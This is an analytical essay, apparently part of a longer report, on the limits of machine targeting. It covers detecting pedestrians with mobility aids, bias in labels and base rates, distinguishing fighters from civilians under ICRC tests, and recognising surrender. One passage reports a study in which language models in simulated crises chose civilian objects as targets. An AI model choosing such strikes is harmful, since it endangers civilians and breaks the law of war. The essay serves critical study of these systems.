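What people wear or lean on can give them an unusual outline. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed students acting as users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, then trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of pedestrian. They scored each detector by average precision, which rises as the detector finds more members of a category and makes fewer mistaken detections. The best score was 88.9 per cent for people alone in wheelchairs, 66.2 per cent for pedestrians without aids and 26.5 per cent for people with canes.

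The detectors often labelled people with canes as ordinary pedestrians, so the low score for canes does not mean that these people went undetected. The high scores for wheelchairs do not show how well an ordinary detector, without such training, would do. The result still matters for the next stage of the chain, because a classifier that looks for weapons would have very little to distinguish a cane from a rifle barrel. A cane is two or three centimetres thick, about the same as a rifle barrel, and either would be at most one pixel wide from 100 metres up, even in a full-resolution photograph.

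*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a collection of more than 17,000 images, including some of people on crutches, but all the scenes are indoors, in places such as hospitals. A detector's good score on these images would be weak evidence that it could recognise a wounded man on a farm track.

Clothing can cause a system to fail even when it makes the wearer brighter. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three cars at a dummy in the dark for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. In some trials the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips at the joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Two of the cars never slowed for the dummy when it wore the strips, although both slowed for it in plain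 black clothes under some lighting. The third car stopped in all but one of its 53 trials. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the figure into segments. They tested whole braking systems, so the fault could also lie in the rule for when to brake.

A long robe might cause similar trouble because it hides the legs. But a person in a robe still has a complete outline, though its shape is different, so the higher miss rates that Khoshkdahan and colleagues found for hidden legs may not apply.

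### From one place to another

Most detectors learn what a person looks like from pictures of rich countries. All seven models in the Montreal study were first trained on COCO photographs. Xiang and colleagues reproduce estimates that 89 per cent of COCO's pictures come from high-income economies, 3 per cent from Africa and 0.4 per cent from low-income economies. FHIBE's makers designed it for diversity, and 45 per cent of its pictures come from Africa, but only 0.3 per cent, or about 30 pictures, come from low-income economies. The World Bank classes Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan as low-income.

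These shares are a reason to expect worse performance in such places, but they do not measure it. In the Montreal study, Liu and colleagues tested their models on a much smaller change of setting, using two clips from the same car park on the same day. One clip came from a recording that had also supplied training pictures, and the other came from a separate recording. On a standard tracking score, which combines finding people with keeping their identities consistent, the best result for cane users was above 60 per cent on the first clip and below 10 per cent on the second. The second clip was over five times as long, which gives a tracker more chances to lose someone, so the change of recording may explain only part of the drop.

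Weather also affects results. In the revised street study by Li and colleagues, rain raised the average miss rate from 17.9 to 29.1 per cent for adults and from 39.2 to 50.6 per cent for children, although the rainy pictures contained very few children. Snow and fog were too rare in their pictures to test. In the simulator, Pathiraja and colleagues found that heavy fog could also produce false detections, with confidence scores as high as 0.8. A confidence threshold chosen in clear weather would let many of these through.

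When an army takes a model from one war to another, the terrain, clothes, season and often the camera change at once. The studies above give good reason to expect the model to be less accurate, but they provide no way to calculate how much less.

### Seen, but taken for a threat

Experiments outside the military have found that a model's judgement of a person can depend on which group that person seems to belong to.

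Xiang and colleagues showed their photographs to BLIP-2, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Among other questions, they asked what crime the person had committed, which a photograph of someone standing in a street cannot show. BLIP-2 nevertheless gave toxic replies, and did so more often for men, people with darker skin, and people of African or Asian ancestry. Even when the question was a neutral one about someone's job, it sometimes answered "drug dealer" or "thief".

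A biased description matters most if it changes a decision. For *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,157 descriptions of traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then added one detail about the pedestrian, left everything else the same, and asked language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, answered yes in 92 per cent of scenes that gave no gender, but in only 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was paralysed. The larger GPT-4o answered yes almost every time, and most of its differences between groups were not significant.

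When the models were given pictures instead of text, the direction of the bias varied by model. Qwen-2.5-VL's answer was to stop the car for 7 per cent of people it classified as fair-skinned and none it classified as dark-skinned. For SPHINX, the figures were 20 per cent of people it classified as Black and 10 per cent of those it classified as white. This test is weaker than the text test because the models themselves guessed each pedestrian's group and the scenes were not identical. Neither team tested a military classifier, and stopping a car is a different decision from attacking a person. The results are still relevant because they show that a system can detect someone clearly and still treat them differently because of an irrelevant trait.

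In a military system, the bias could enter with the labels. To train a model to recognise fighters, someone has to mark the fighters in footage. An annotator cannot tell from aerial footage whether a person belongs to an armed group, and may use a proxy, such as whether the person is a man of fighting age. Neither age nor sex makes anyone a lawful target, but a model trained on such labels will learn to use height, build and gait because those features predict the label.

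An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the test footage shows 100 men, of whom 20 are fighters, and the annotators have marked all 100 as fighters. A model that matches every label scores 100 per cent, although it has classified 80 civilians as fighters. The rarer fighters are in the population, the more civilians such a model would misclassify. Only a test against better information, such as who actually belonged to the group, would reveal the error. The labels could get worse if an army records the men it has killed as fighters and uses the footage for further training.

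This argument about how models learn is sound, but it is not a measurement of any weapon in service. To measure the bias, an outsider would need the training labels and independent knowledge of the people in the footage.

The two kinds of inequality may also affect different people. Detectors tend to miss children, whereas treating fighting age as a sign that someone is a combatant would put adult men at the greatest risk of deliberate attack.

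Women may be left out of the analysis at a later stage. In *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, Whelan and Frant (2026) gave three leading language models 13 written conflict scenarios and scored how well the replies took women into account. The average score was 0.65 out of 1 when the prompt named groups such as displaced women, but 0.08 when it was as terse as a real field report. Whelan and Frant campaign for the policy framework behind the scoring. Their test used no images, so the result bears more on planning than on recognition. An officer who asks such a model about the effects of a strike may get an answer that omits the effects on women.

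### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to train on more pictures of the people a detector misses. Xiang and colleagues paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and about $450,000 more for checks, legal work and a data platform. They kept 10,318 pictures for their final collection, FHIBE, at about $74 each, not counting researchers' pay. An army could afford that, but it would find it harder to get pictures of children in a war zone. Brandão notes that privacy is an obstacle even on ordinary streets, and that some countries may restrict photographing children. FHIBE includes nobody under 18, so it cannot be used to check the gap between adults and children, which is the largest and best established. Its subjects are also mostly close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, unlike people in drone footage.

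Training on more pictures of children may not close the gap. When Li and colleagues cut the number of adults in their test to a fifth, the gap remained, so the mix of people in the test was not the cause. Their result does not show what retraining on more children would do. If the gap exists because a child covers too few pixels, the remedy is a better camera or a lower flight.

Testing a detector in the place where it will operate takes fewer resources than retraining it, but measuring its performance on small groups still requires a lot of data. If the true miss rate for children is 44 per cent, a tester needs about 380 independent examples of children to measure it to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The night-time part of Li and colleagues' data had 68 labelled children, which gives a margin of about 12 points. The tester would have to collect another 380 or so examples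 for each new region or season, and a full trial before deployment would have to cover much else.

A third option is to set a lower confidence threshold for the groups that a detector tends to miss. But the system cannot apply a lower threshold only to children before it has identified them, so in practice it would have to lower the threshold for every small mark, including those on goats and bushes. In the invented test with 900 empty patches of ground, the detector raised 45 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 and 180 at 0.2. If 300 of the patches were child-sized and it used 0.2 for those only, it would raise 30 + 60 = 90 false alarms. The street study has no real figures to replace these, because Li and colleagues did not calculate false alarms by group. They had labelled only clearly visible pedestrians, so they could not always tell a false mark from a mark on someone they had left out.

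The adjustment for the label "fighter" would go the other way. If a classifier mislabels civilian young men as fighters more often than it does other civilians, its makers could require a higher score before it labels a young man a fighter. It would then mislabel fewer civilians but miss more of the real fighters, many of whom are young men. It would also have to estimate each person's age and sex first, and those estimates could be wrong.

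The alternative is to keep such traits away from the classifier. Yoldas and colleagues favour this for driving, because on average their models produced a decision to stop more often when the text did not describe the pedestrian, although one model, Mistral, showed the reverse. Traits are harder to remove from an image than from a text description, because a person's age and sex show in the same outline and movements that the classifier needs to recognise what the person is doing.

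## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian?

Even if a detector found every person equally well, the classifier would still have to pick out the fighters. It has to infer this from what people wear and carry, how they move, who they are with, where they are and sometimes who they phone.

### What each cue is worth

A uniform is the best visible evidence that someone belongs to an army, and in a war between two regular armies it is usually enough to tell fighters from civilians. But medics and chaplains wear uniforms too, and civilians can buy camouflage clothing. The absence of a uniform is much weaker evidence that someone is a civilian, because a fighter in an irregular armed group can look exactly like one. These groups rarely enrol their members formally and do not consistently dress them in uniform, according to the ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*.

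A weapon shows that someone could do harm, but it is weak evidence that they are a fighter where families keep rifles to guard against thieves or wolves. A police officer may also carry the same model as a fighter. The type of weapon helps, because civilians hardly ever keep mortars for protection, and the ICRC accepts that carrying certain weapons can openly express a continuous combat function. An unarmed person can also be a lawful target, for example if they radio the position of troops to an enemy who is about to shell those troops.

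The longer a machine tracks people's movements, the more evidence it gathers about whether they are fighters. People who keep their distance from each other and run from cover to cover are probably trained soldiers, though civilians who have learned to fear drones may do the same. Errands can look like preparations for an attack, as American analysts found after a 2021 strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. The ICRC allows an attacker to infer a continuous combat function from repeated participation in the fighting, but a tracker that loses people behind a hedge cannot establish that a man filmed today is the same man filmed last week.

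Fighters spend time with other fighters, but also with relatives, cooks and prisoners. Under the ICRC's guidance, recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists can be civilians even if they accompany an armed group continuously, unless they also take a direct part in the fighting. The same is usually true of contractors who travel with a regular army.

Location can be strong evidence of who is a fighter in a front-line trench, but poor evidence almost anywhere else. An ammunition factory is a lawful target, but the experts the ICRC consulted generally agreed that its civilian workers are not. A civilian who brings food to soldiers at the front also takes no direct part in hostilities, however close he is to the fighting.

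Communications data can cover hours that no camera recorded. They may show that a phone was near three ambushes, and the content of a message can identify a lookout when images cannot. But the data may not show who was using the phone, because relatives share phones and owners sell them. A search for everyone who often calls a commander will also find his brother, his doctor and his creditor. The ICRC rejects family ties and abstract affiliation as tests of membership in an armed group because they are prone to error and abuse.

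Several cues identify a fighter much more reliably than one does, but only if the cues do not share a cause. A farmer near the front may carry a rifle, walk at night to avoid drones and phone a cousin in the militia, all because of where he lives. A model that treats these as three independent signs that he is a fighter is counting his location three times.

### What an image can show about direct participation

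For a civilian who belongs to no armed group, the label depends on whether a particular act passes all three ICRC tests. The table pairs acts that could look the same on camera. Some examples come from the ICRC's guidance, and others apply its tests to new cases.

| What the camera shows | Direct participation | No direct participation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian driving a truck of ammunition | He is supplying a gun position at the front | He is driving from a factory to a port | Direct causation |
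| A woman looking into a building | She is showing attackers where soldiers are sheltering | She is looking for her son | Threshold of harm |
| Civilians standing in the way of an attack | They give fighters physical cover from infantry | They stand on a bridge to deter an air strike | Direct causation |
| A man lifting a mine out of a track | He is opening the way for an assault | He wants to reach his field | Link to the conflict |
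| A man shooting at soldiers | He is helping the other side | He is defending his family from an unlawful attack | Link to the conflict |

An image helps most with the threshold of harm, which concerns the harm an act is likely to cause. It may show a man aiming a launcher or burying a mine, and the attacker need not wait for him to cause harm. But harm can also be invisible, as when someone taps the enemy command's telephones.

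Whether an act counts as directly causing harm can depend on the wider operation it belongs to, which an image rarely shows. The truck driver's status depends on where he will unload. The truck is a lawful target even on the way to the port, but the attacker must then count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. For the people standing in the way, status depends partly on the attacker's weapon, since a human body can block a rifleman but not a bomb. The ICRC's experts could not agree on when such volunteers take a direct part in hostilities.

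A camera is of almost no use with computer attacks. Saito and colleagues describe a volunteer who launches an attack on military computer systems from a personal device, and another who gives an autonomous hacking system a goal and then leaves it to run. Both would look like someone sitting at a laptop, but Saito and colleagues conclude that only the volunteer who launches the attack meets the ICRC's causation test.

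The link to the conflict, which lawyers call the belligerent nexus, depends on which side the act is designed to help, not on the person's private motives. The ICRC's experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine such motives in a split-second decision. Leaving them out makes the test somewhat easier for a machine, which could learn that people who fire mortars at a base are usually fighting for one side. It would still have trouble with a gunfight, where the gunmen may be insurgents, robbers or villagers protecting themselves.

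Lawyers also disagree about the correct label. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that the ICRC's tests give humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and cover too few activities. The ICRC's own experts disagreed about whether building a homemade bomb can count as direct participation. Two armies acting in good faith could therefore label the same footage differently, and a model trained by one would reproduce that army's reading of the law.

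### What the published scores measure

Several public collections of aerial images have labels such as "soldier" and "civilian", and detectors score well on them. In *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLOv8 model on 12 classes of military and civilian objects. Its average precision was 94.3 per cent for soldiers, 93.5 for soldiers in camouflage, 87.2 for civilians and 90.2 for weapons.

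Labelling a civilian as a soldier lowers the model's score for soldiers by the same amount as labelling a bush as a soldier. A lawyer would want to know what share of the civilians the model labelled as soldiers, which Al-Omari and colleagues do not report.

How these collections are built can make the task much easier than it would be in war. *Military objects in military environments* (Shatnawi, 2025) combines photographs of civilians with 982 images of soldiers made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, because few real drone pictures of soldiers are public. A later description, *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026), explains that the photographs were screened to keep civilians visually distinct from soldiers. A detector trained on the collection reached a mean average precision of 89.6 per cent across four classes (soldiers, civilians, tanks and drones).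 It could have separated soldiers from civilians by learning the difference between a game and a photograph. Even if it learned to look for helmets instead, the screening had removed the people hardest to classify.

Some other collections do not label soldiers and civilians separately. According to *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), all seven classes in KIIT-MiTA, a set of military drone images, are military. They include "soldier" but not "civilian", so a detector trained only on these images must either call a person a soldier or leave that person unmarked. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, also criticise the set for not covering the variety of real conditions. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) used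 newly filmed military scenes but merged all people into one class, "person". GewisLab's *AMAD-5*, a copy of a public drone collection, does separate the two, with 13,372 boxes labelled "civilian" and 11,773 labelled "soldier", but it does not mention what group anyone belonged to or what they had done.

No public benchmark appears to label people as combatants and civilians in the legal sense. Building one would require independent knowledge of the people in the footage, perhaps from a later investigation, just as testing for biased labels would. Pierson writes that targeting may require an analyst to distinguish a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that such detailed labels are hard to obtain. Those tanks differ in shape, but a person who has joined a militia may look no different from a neighbour who hasn't.

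Al-Omari and colleagues do not say how far the camera was from the weapons, which makes their detection scores hard to interpret. A rifle a metre long and three centimetres thick, filmed from 100 metres with the NOMAD camera, would be about 12 pixels long in ordinary video but only a third of a pixel thick, so its colour would blend into the ground. If the frame were shrunk to the 640 pixels they used, the rifle would be four pixels long. The weapons their model found must mostly have been much closer, or filmed through a longer lens. With the NOMAD lens and ordinary video, a drone would have to come within about 18 metres for the rifle to be two pixels thick.

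Finding a weapon is also only the first step in identifying a fighter. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a detector for security cameras that considers the holder's posture as well as the gun. A military classifier would also need to distinguish threatening poses from harmless ones and aggressors from victims, and the paper leaves both tasks to future work.

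Action recognition, which labels what someone is doing across a series of video frames, might supply some of the missing context. A typical program tracks the person's outline or joints through the clip and compares the pattern with examples of actions such as digging or throwing. Distance is again a problem. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) lists a flying height of only 2 to 8 metres for UAV-Human, a widely used dataset for this task. In ordinary video from the NOMAD camera, a man lying under a drone would be about 256 pixels long at 8 metres, compared with 20 at 100 metres. A high score on UAV-Human would therefore be weak evidence that a program could recognise actions from the height at which military drones fly. Even a correct label of "digging" would not show whether the man is burying a mine or planting crops.

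### General-purpose models

Vision-language models do not need a fixed list of classes. A user can ask one whether a man is armed and what else might explain his behaviour, so in principle the model could use context that a detector does not.

Early results on military recognition were modest. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 55 and 65 per cent on one dataset, depending on how the testers asked the question. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. *Multimodal Analysis of State-Funded News Coverage of the Israel-Hamas War* (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-VL, to sort frames of war news into types of scene, a much easier task than telling fighters from civilians. The model classified 694 of 799 frames correctly (86.9 per cent), but it sometimes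 labelled pictures of Ebrahim Raisi, a cleric who was president of Iran, as religious ritual.

Small changes in the wording of instructions can affect results more than the choice of model. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), researchers asked a vision-language model to describe clips, mostly from films, web videos and news, and to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they were visible. 91 per cent of its descriptions ended with a statement that none were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. With a neutral prompt, 6 per cent contained such a statement. A second program, which searched the dialogue for threats, marked 715 lines when the definition of a threat included giving orders and 129 when it covered only threats of violence. An army that words its instructions badly could make similar errors without noticing.

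The best current models answer most simple questions correctly, but not consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

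Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores may be lower than they would be on easier questions. They may also be higher than they would be in war, because nobody in the pictures was trying to hide. The consistent score matters more for a drone, which sees the same person many times from changing angles. If the label switches between "fighter" and "civilian", somebody must decide how many "fighter" results are enough to attack. A threshold of one in ten would turn occasional errors into attacks, while requiring ten in ten would let many fighters go.

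Harder visual tests give far lower scores. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, no model answered more than 27.5 per cent of the counting questions or 50 per cent of the visual reasoning questions correctly. Counting matters because an attacker must estimate how many civilians are near the target. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported a best model score of 10.6 per cent on puzzles that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Newer models have come out since, and the puzzles are abstract drawings, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models recognise a rifle. But a system must search an image methodically to find every person in a crowded street.

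A designer who wants a model to abstain from tasks it does badly would do better to identify those tasks with outside tests than to rely on its own predictions. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), models predicted how many questions of various kinds they would get right. Their predictions identified the harder of two kinds in 52 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance, and in 58 to 68 per cent when the researchers showed them different examples. The average scores of other models identified the harder kind in 94 per cent of pairs.

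Good perception would not guarantee lawful decisions either. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions from text alone, so they had no images to misread. All three models chose civilian objects as targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

### Why the same model works at a trench and fails in a town

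Suppose, though, that somebody builds a classifier that flags 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of civilians. Whether an attacker could trust its flags depends on the base rate, which is how common fighters are among the people it observes:

share of flags that are right = (fighters × 0.90) ÷ (fighters × 0.90 + civilians × 0.05)

In a town of 1,000 people with 10 fighters, the classifier flags 9 of the fighters and 5 per cent of the 990 civilians, or about 50 people. If 500 of the 1,000 are fighters, it flags 450 of them and 25 civilians.

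| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 92.5% |

At a trench line, where fighters are common, 19 of every 20 people the system flagged would be fighters, and operators would learn to trust it. If they then used it in the town with the same settings, about 17 of every 20 people it flagged would be civilians. Operators could not detect this from the overall accuracy, which is slightly higher in the town. Only one person in 100 there is a fighter, so even a program that flagged nobody would be 99 per cent accurate.

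For 95 per cent of flags in the town to be right, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one civilian in 2,000 while still finding 90 per cent of the fighters. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce false flags, but the classifier would miss more fighters. Another option is to require a second cue. If that cue were as accurate as the classifier and independent of it, the two together would flag about 8 fighters and 2 or 3 civilians, so about 77 per cent of the people flagged by both would be fighters. But the farmer whose rifle, night walks and phone calls all have the same cause would probably be flagged by both.

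Watching people for longer can increase the risk to civilians. If the classifier reassessed everyone each hour and its errors were independent, a civilian would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false flag in 12 hours. In practice, the errors would tend to recur for the same people, as they do with a man lying still in the grass. The classifier would then flag fewer civilians, but an operator might take the repeated flags as confirmation.

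One reply is that a commander can use the system on a stretch of trench for a few hours instead of in the town. This raises the proportion of fighters among the people there, which helps more than any improvement to the model would. The argument is sound when good evidence from another source shows that nearly everyone in the area is a fighter, and when this stays true while the system is active. It is strongest for a fixed military position that civilians left long ago, and much weaker for a village after an evacuation order, because people too old, ill or stubborn to leave are still civilians.

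The commander cannot get that evidence from the classifier. In the town with 10 fighters, it flags about 59 people. Anyone who assumed that all of them were fighters would conclude that fighters made up nearly 6 per cent of the population, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

The few civilians who remain near a trench may also be harder to classify than those in the town, because they may wear old army jackets against the cold, carry tools and run between buildings. Suppose 20 of them are among 500 fighters, and the false alarm rate for them is 40 per cent instead of 5. The system would flag 450 fighters and 8 civilians. More than 98 per cent of its flags would be right, even though it would mistake two in five of the civilians for fighters.

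## Can a machine recognise surrender?

A soldier in a trench is a lawful target until he drops his rifle and stands up with his hands in the air. A system that has already recognised him as a soldier must then detect that he is surrendering.

### The stages of surrender

*The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) divides surrender into three stages. First, a soldier makes clear that he intends to stop fighting. Next, he follows the other side's instructions while they approach, restrain and search him. Finally, he is in their custody, and they must treat him as a prisoner. At any stage, a hostile act or an attempt to escape ends his protection.

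No treaty lists the signs that clearly express an intent to surrender. On land, the usual ones are laying down weapons and raising the hands. In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an insurgent in the Hungarian uprising of 1956 who carried a hidden handgun, argued with an officer and then drew the gun. The court was not convinced that he had laid down his arms, and held that a person in such circumstances must at least raise his hands.

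The ICRC's commentary accepts that a soldier taken by surprise may surrender by raising his arms even if he is still carrying weapons. A program that recognises surrender only when a soldier has put down his weapons would therefore miss some valid surrenders. A tank crew may signal surrender by turning the main gun away and climbing out. Aircrew have no accepted sign, though they can announce their surrender by radio, jettison their weapons or lower the landing gear.

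States disagree about whether a white flag can signal surrender. The Dominican Republic's military manual treats it as a possible sign of surrender, but several other states do not. Traditionally, the flag means only that one side wants to talk. During the Battle of Goose Green in 1982, a British lieutenant and two soldiers walked towards a white flag to accept what they thought was a surrender, and Argentine fire killed them. The incident is still disputed, but one group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another, unaware of the flag, fought on. A system that recognised the flag perfectly would still have to work out which soldiers it covered.

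The same problem arises without a flag. Jasutis and colleagues describe several soldiers emerging with their hands up from a trench 50 metres away while others keep shooting. Only those who have surrendered are protected, so a system must assign each person a status and keep it matched to the right person as they move.

A machine must also judge what people do after they appear to surrender. In another of the guide's examples, 40 men lay down their weapons and walk towards the enemy's trenches, and 20 of them start to run 50 metres away. They may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire. One relevant fact is whether anyone had told them to walk slowly. A camera could measure their speed exactly without showing why they ran or what they had heard.

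Jasutis and colleagues say in one passage that protection begins when a soldier clearly expresses his intention to surrender, but in another that it begins only when the other side has accepted the surrender as genuine and has him in its power. The treaty supports the first view, because Article 41 lists a clear expression of intent and being in enemy hands as separate grounds for protection. A weapon therefore has to respond to the gesture of surrender before anyone has taken the soldier prisoner.

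### Can anyone surrender to an aircraft?

Under the US Law of War Manual, an offer of surrender protects a soldier only if the other side can feasibly accept it, meaning that taking custody of him must be practical and safe. Article 41 does not contain this condition. Suppose the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft, then raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft cannot land to take them prisoner, so they remain lawful targets on this view. The manual does not let an attacker refuse a surrender merely because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient.

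Jasutis and colleagues reject the feasibility condition. They argue that the word "offer" wrongly suggests that the attacker is free to decline. But their own test for an effective surrender is whether the opposing force could reasonably discern the offer and respond to it. They give an example from 1991, when American tanks fitted with plough blades buried Iraqi soldiers in their trenches, including some who had tried to surrender. The two positions differ most when the attacker clearly sees a soldier surrendering but has no means of accepting the surrender in person.

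In Iraq, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had come out of a truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the insurgents could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. The scholar Adam Roberts later called the advice "dogmatic and wrong".

*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), a commentary by two American military lawyers in Articles of War, describes a long-running debate over whether surrender to an aircraft is effective. Under the strict view, it never is, because the crew cannot take custody. The predominant view is that it depends on the circumstances. The commentary favours the second view and applies it to drones, comparing a drone operator to a lone infantryman who meets a group of enemy soldiers and leads them back to his unit. On this account, soldiers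 have surrendered once they raise their hands and follow the drone, even if it is unarmed.

The comparison depends on an operator who can see the soldiers and direct them. An autonomous weapon may have no such operator, which makes it harder to argue that the soldiers are under anyone's control. If that meant they could not surrender to it, the law would not require the weapon to recognise surrender, but the soldiers would have no way to save their lives.

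### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argued that robots would have difficulty recognising surrender even if they could reliably tell military targets from civilian ones. He wrote about the ethics and left the legal questions to others.

His argument begins with perception. A robot might identify an enemy soldier from a human-sized heat signature near a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it must also work out what the soldier is doing, for example whether he has dropped the weapon, left cover and raised his hands.

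The next step concerns context. The signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may understand them differently. Sparrow concludes that a robot cannot simply match gestures to a list and must recognise intentions. He identifies three:

1. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control.
2. He intends the enemy to perceive this.
3. He intends to make it so plain that failing to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable.

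The third intention matters because surrender resembles a promise: making the sign sincerely changes the person's status. Sparrow argues that humans are good at reading such intentions because evolution favoured primates that could tell what others were about to do. Robots lack that history and would also have to detect feigned surrender. He expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

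His argument about perception is now more dated than his argument about context. Machine vision has improved greatly since 2015, and vision-language models can consider a whole scene. The third intention, to surrender, is also easier to recognise than he allows, because people surrendering try to make their purpose obvious, unlike someone burying a mine, and the law requires only that they express it clearly. But people surrendering to a drone may not know what it can detect. They may shout when it has no microphone, or face the wrong way because they cannot tell where its camera is.

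How reliably a robot must recognise surrender depends on the moral standard. Sparrow offers three possibilities without choosing between them: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near-perfect recognition. Someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept a robot that matches real soldiers, but anyone who thinks each surrendering person has a right not to be attacked will want at least the second standard.

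He also considers ways to avoid the problem:

- A human could approve every attack, but the weapon would then need a working radio link and could act no faster than its operator.
- The weapon could attack only people who are firing. Soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which is lawful, and it could no longer attack troops on the move.
- Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons. Many irregular fighters would have none, and a soldier who lost his would be unable to surrender if armies stopped accepting other signs.
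- Armies could confine such weapons to settings with easily recognised signs, such as combat between tanks or at sea.

Sparrow considers the last option the most promising. It offers little help to infantry, for whom he thinks recognition is hardest.

### What gesture datasets measure

A technical solution would probably start with pose estimation, in which a program marks a person's joints in an image and a classifier interprets their positions. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, proposed using pose estimation to recognise surrendering and wounded people. They suggested defining the relevant signs, collecting drone footage from the internet and military archives, labelling it, and training a model that either alerts an operator or aborts the attack. They did not build the dataset or test a model.

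There appears to be no public dataset of surrendering soldiers and no published test of a system for recognising surrender. A larger dataset of acted movements may include people putting their hands up, but it would only test whether a system can recognise that gesture. The nearest evidence comes from research on controlling robots and drones with gestures.

In *UAV-GESTURE* (Perera, Law and Chahl, 2019), a drone hovered in front of eight volunteers on a road through a wheat field and filmed them performing 13 aircraft-handling signals, such as "land" and "move to left". The 119 clips last about 25 minutes in total. A program located each person's joints, cut out patches of the image around the hands and body, and analysed how these looked and moved over the clip. It identified the signal correctly in 91.9 per cent of cases.

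Perera and colleagues filmed volunteers from the front with a low, slow drone so that the whole body would be visible. They warn that a camera pointing almost straight down makes the head and shoulders look too large and hides most of the rest of the body. The volunteers repeated each signal five to ten times, in clips averaging 12.5 seconds. A frightened soldier who surrenders may raise his hands only once, and a wall or his own body may hide his wrists.

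For *FR-GESTURE*, Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues (2026) photographed seven people, from 1 to 7 metres away, making 12 signals for a ground robot that assists firefighters and other rescuers. In this system, raised hands mean "I need help", and raised hands with the palms crossed above the head mean that the operation has finished. A model trained on these pictures might recognise a surrendering soldier's posture perfectly but classify it as a request for help. This supports Sparrow's point about context, although a designer could give the gesture a different meaning in a military system.

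The same experiment shows how much a model's score can depend on whether the person in a test picture also appears in the training pictures. Foteinos and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a gesture's examples that the model detects with the share of its labels for that gesture that are right. They first used pictures of all seven people in both training and testing, then tested the models on someone absent from the training pictures.

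| Model | F1 score, people mixed | F1 score, unseen person |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.4% | 87.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.5% | 65.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90.9% | 39.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.1% | 52.2% |

The second test had only one participant, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But an army's system would nearly always face strangers, and they would be wearing helmets, body armour and gloves. The seven volunteers were students in ordinary clothes.

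Every picture in FR-GESTURE shows one of the 12 signals, so the test cannot measure how often a model would mistake an ordinary movement for a signal. Soldiers also lift their arms to climb out of a trench, throw a grenade or carry a load, so any useful test of surrender recognition would need many examples of such movements.

Larger collections exist, but they have similar limits. According to Foteinos and colleagues, one called URGR has nearly 350,000 pictures of 16 people at distances of up to 25 metres, but covers only five commands. Another, MD-UHGRD, was filmed from a drone no more than 3 metres up. De Melo, Rothrock and colleagues (2020) added computer-generated videos to real ones in *Robot Control Gestures (RoCoG)* because good labelled recordings of people are hard to collect. The same approach could supply surrender scenes, but the animators would first have to decide what surrender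 looks like.

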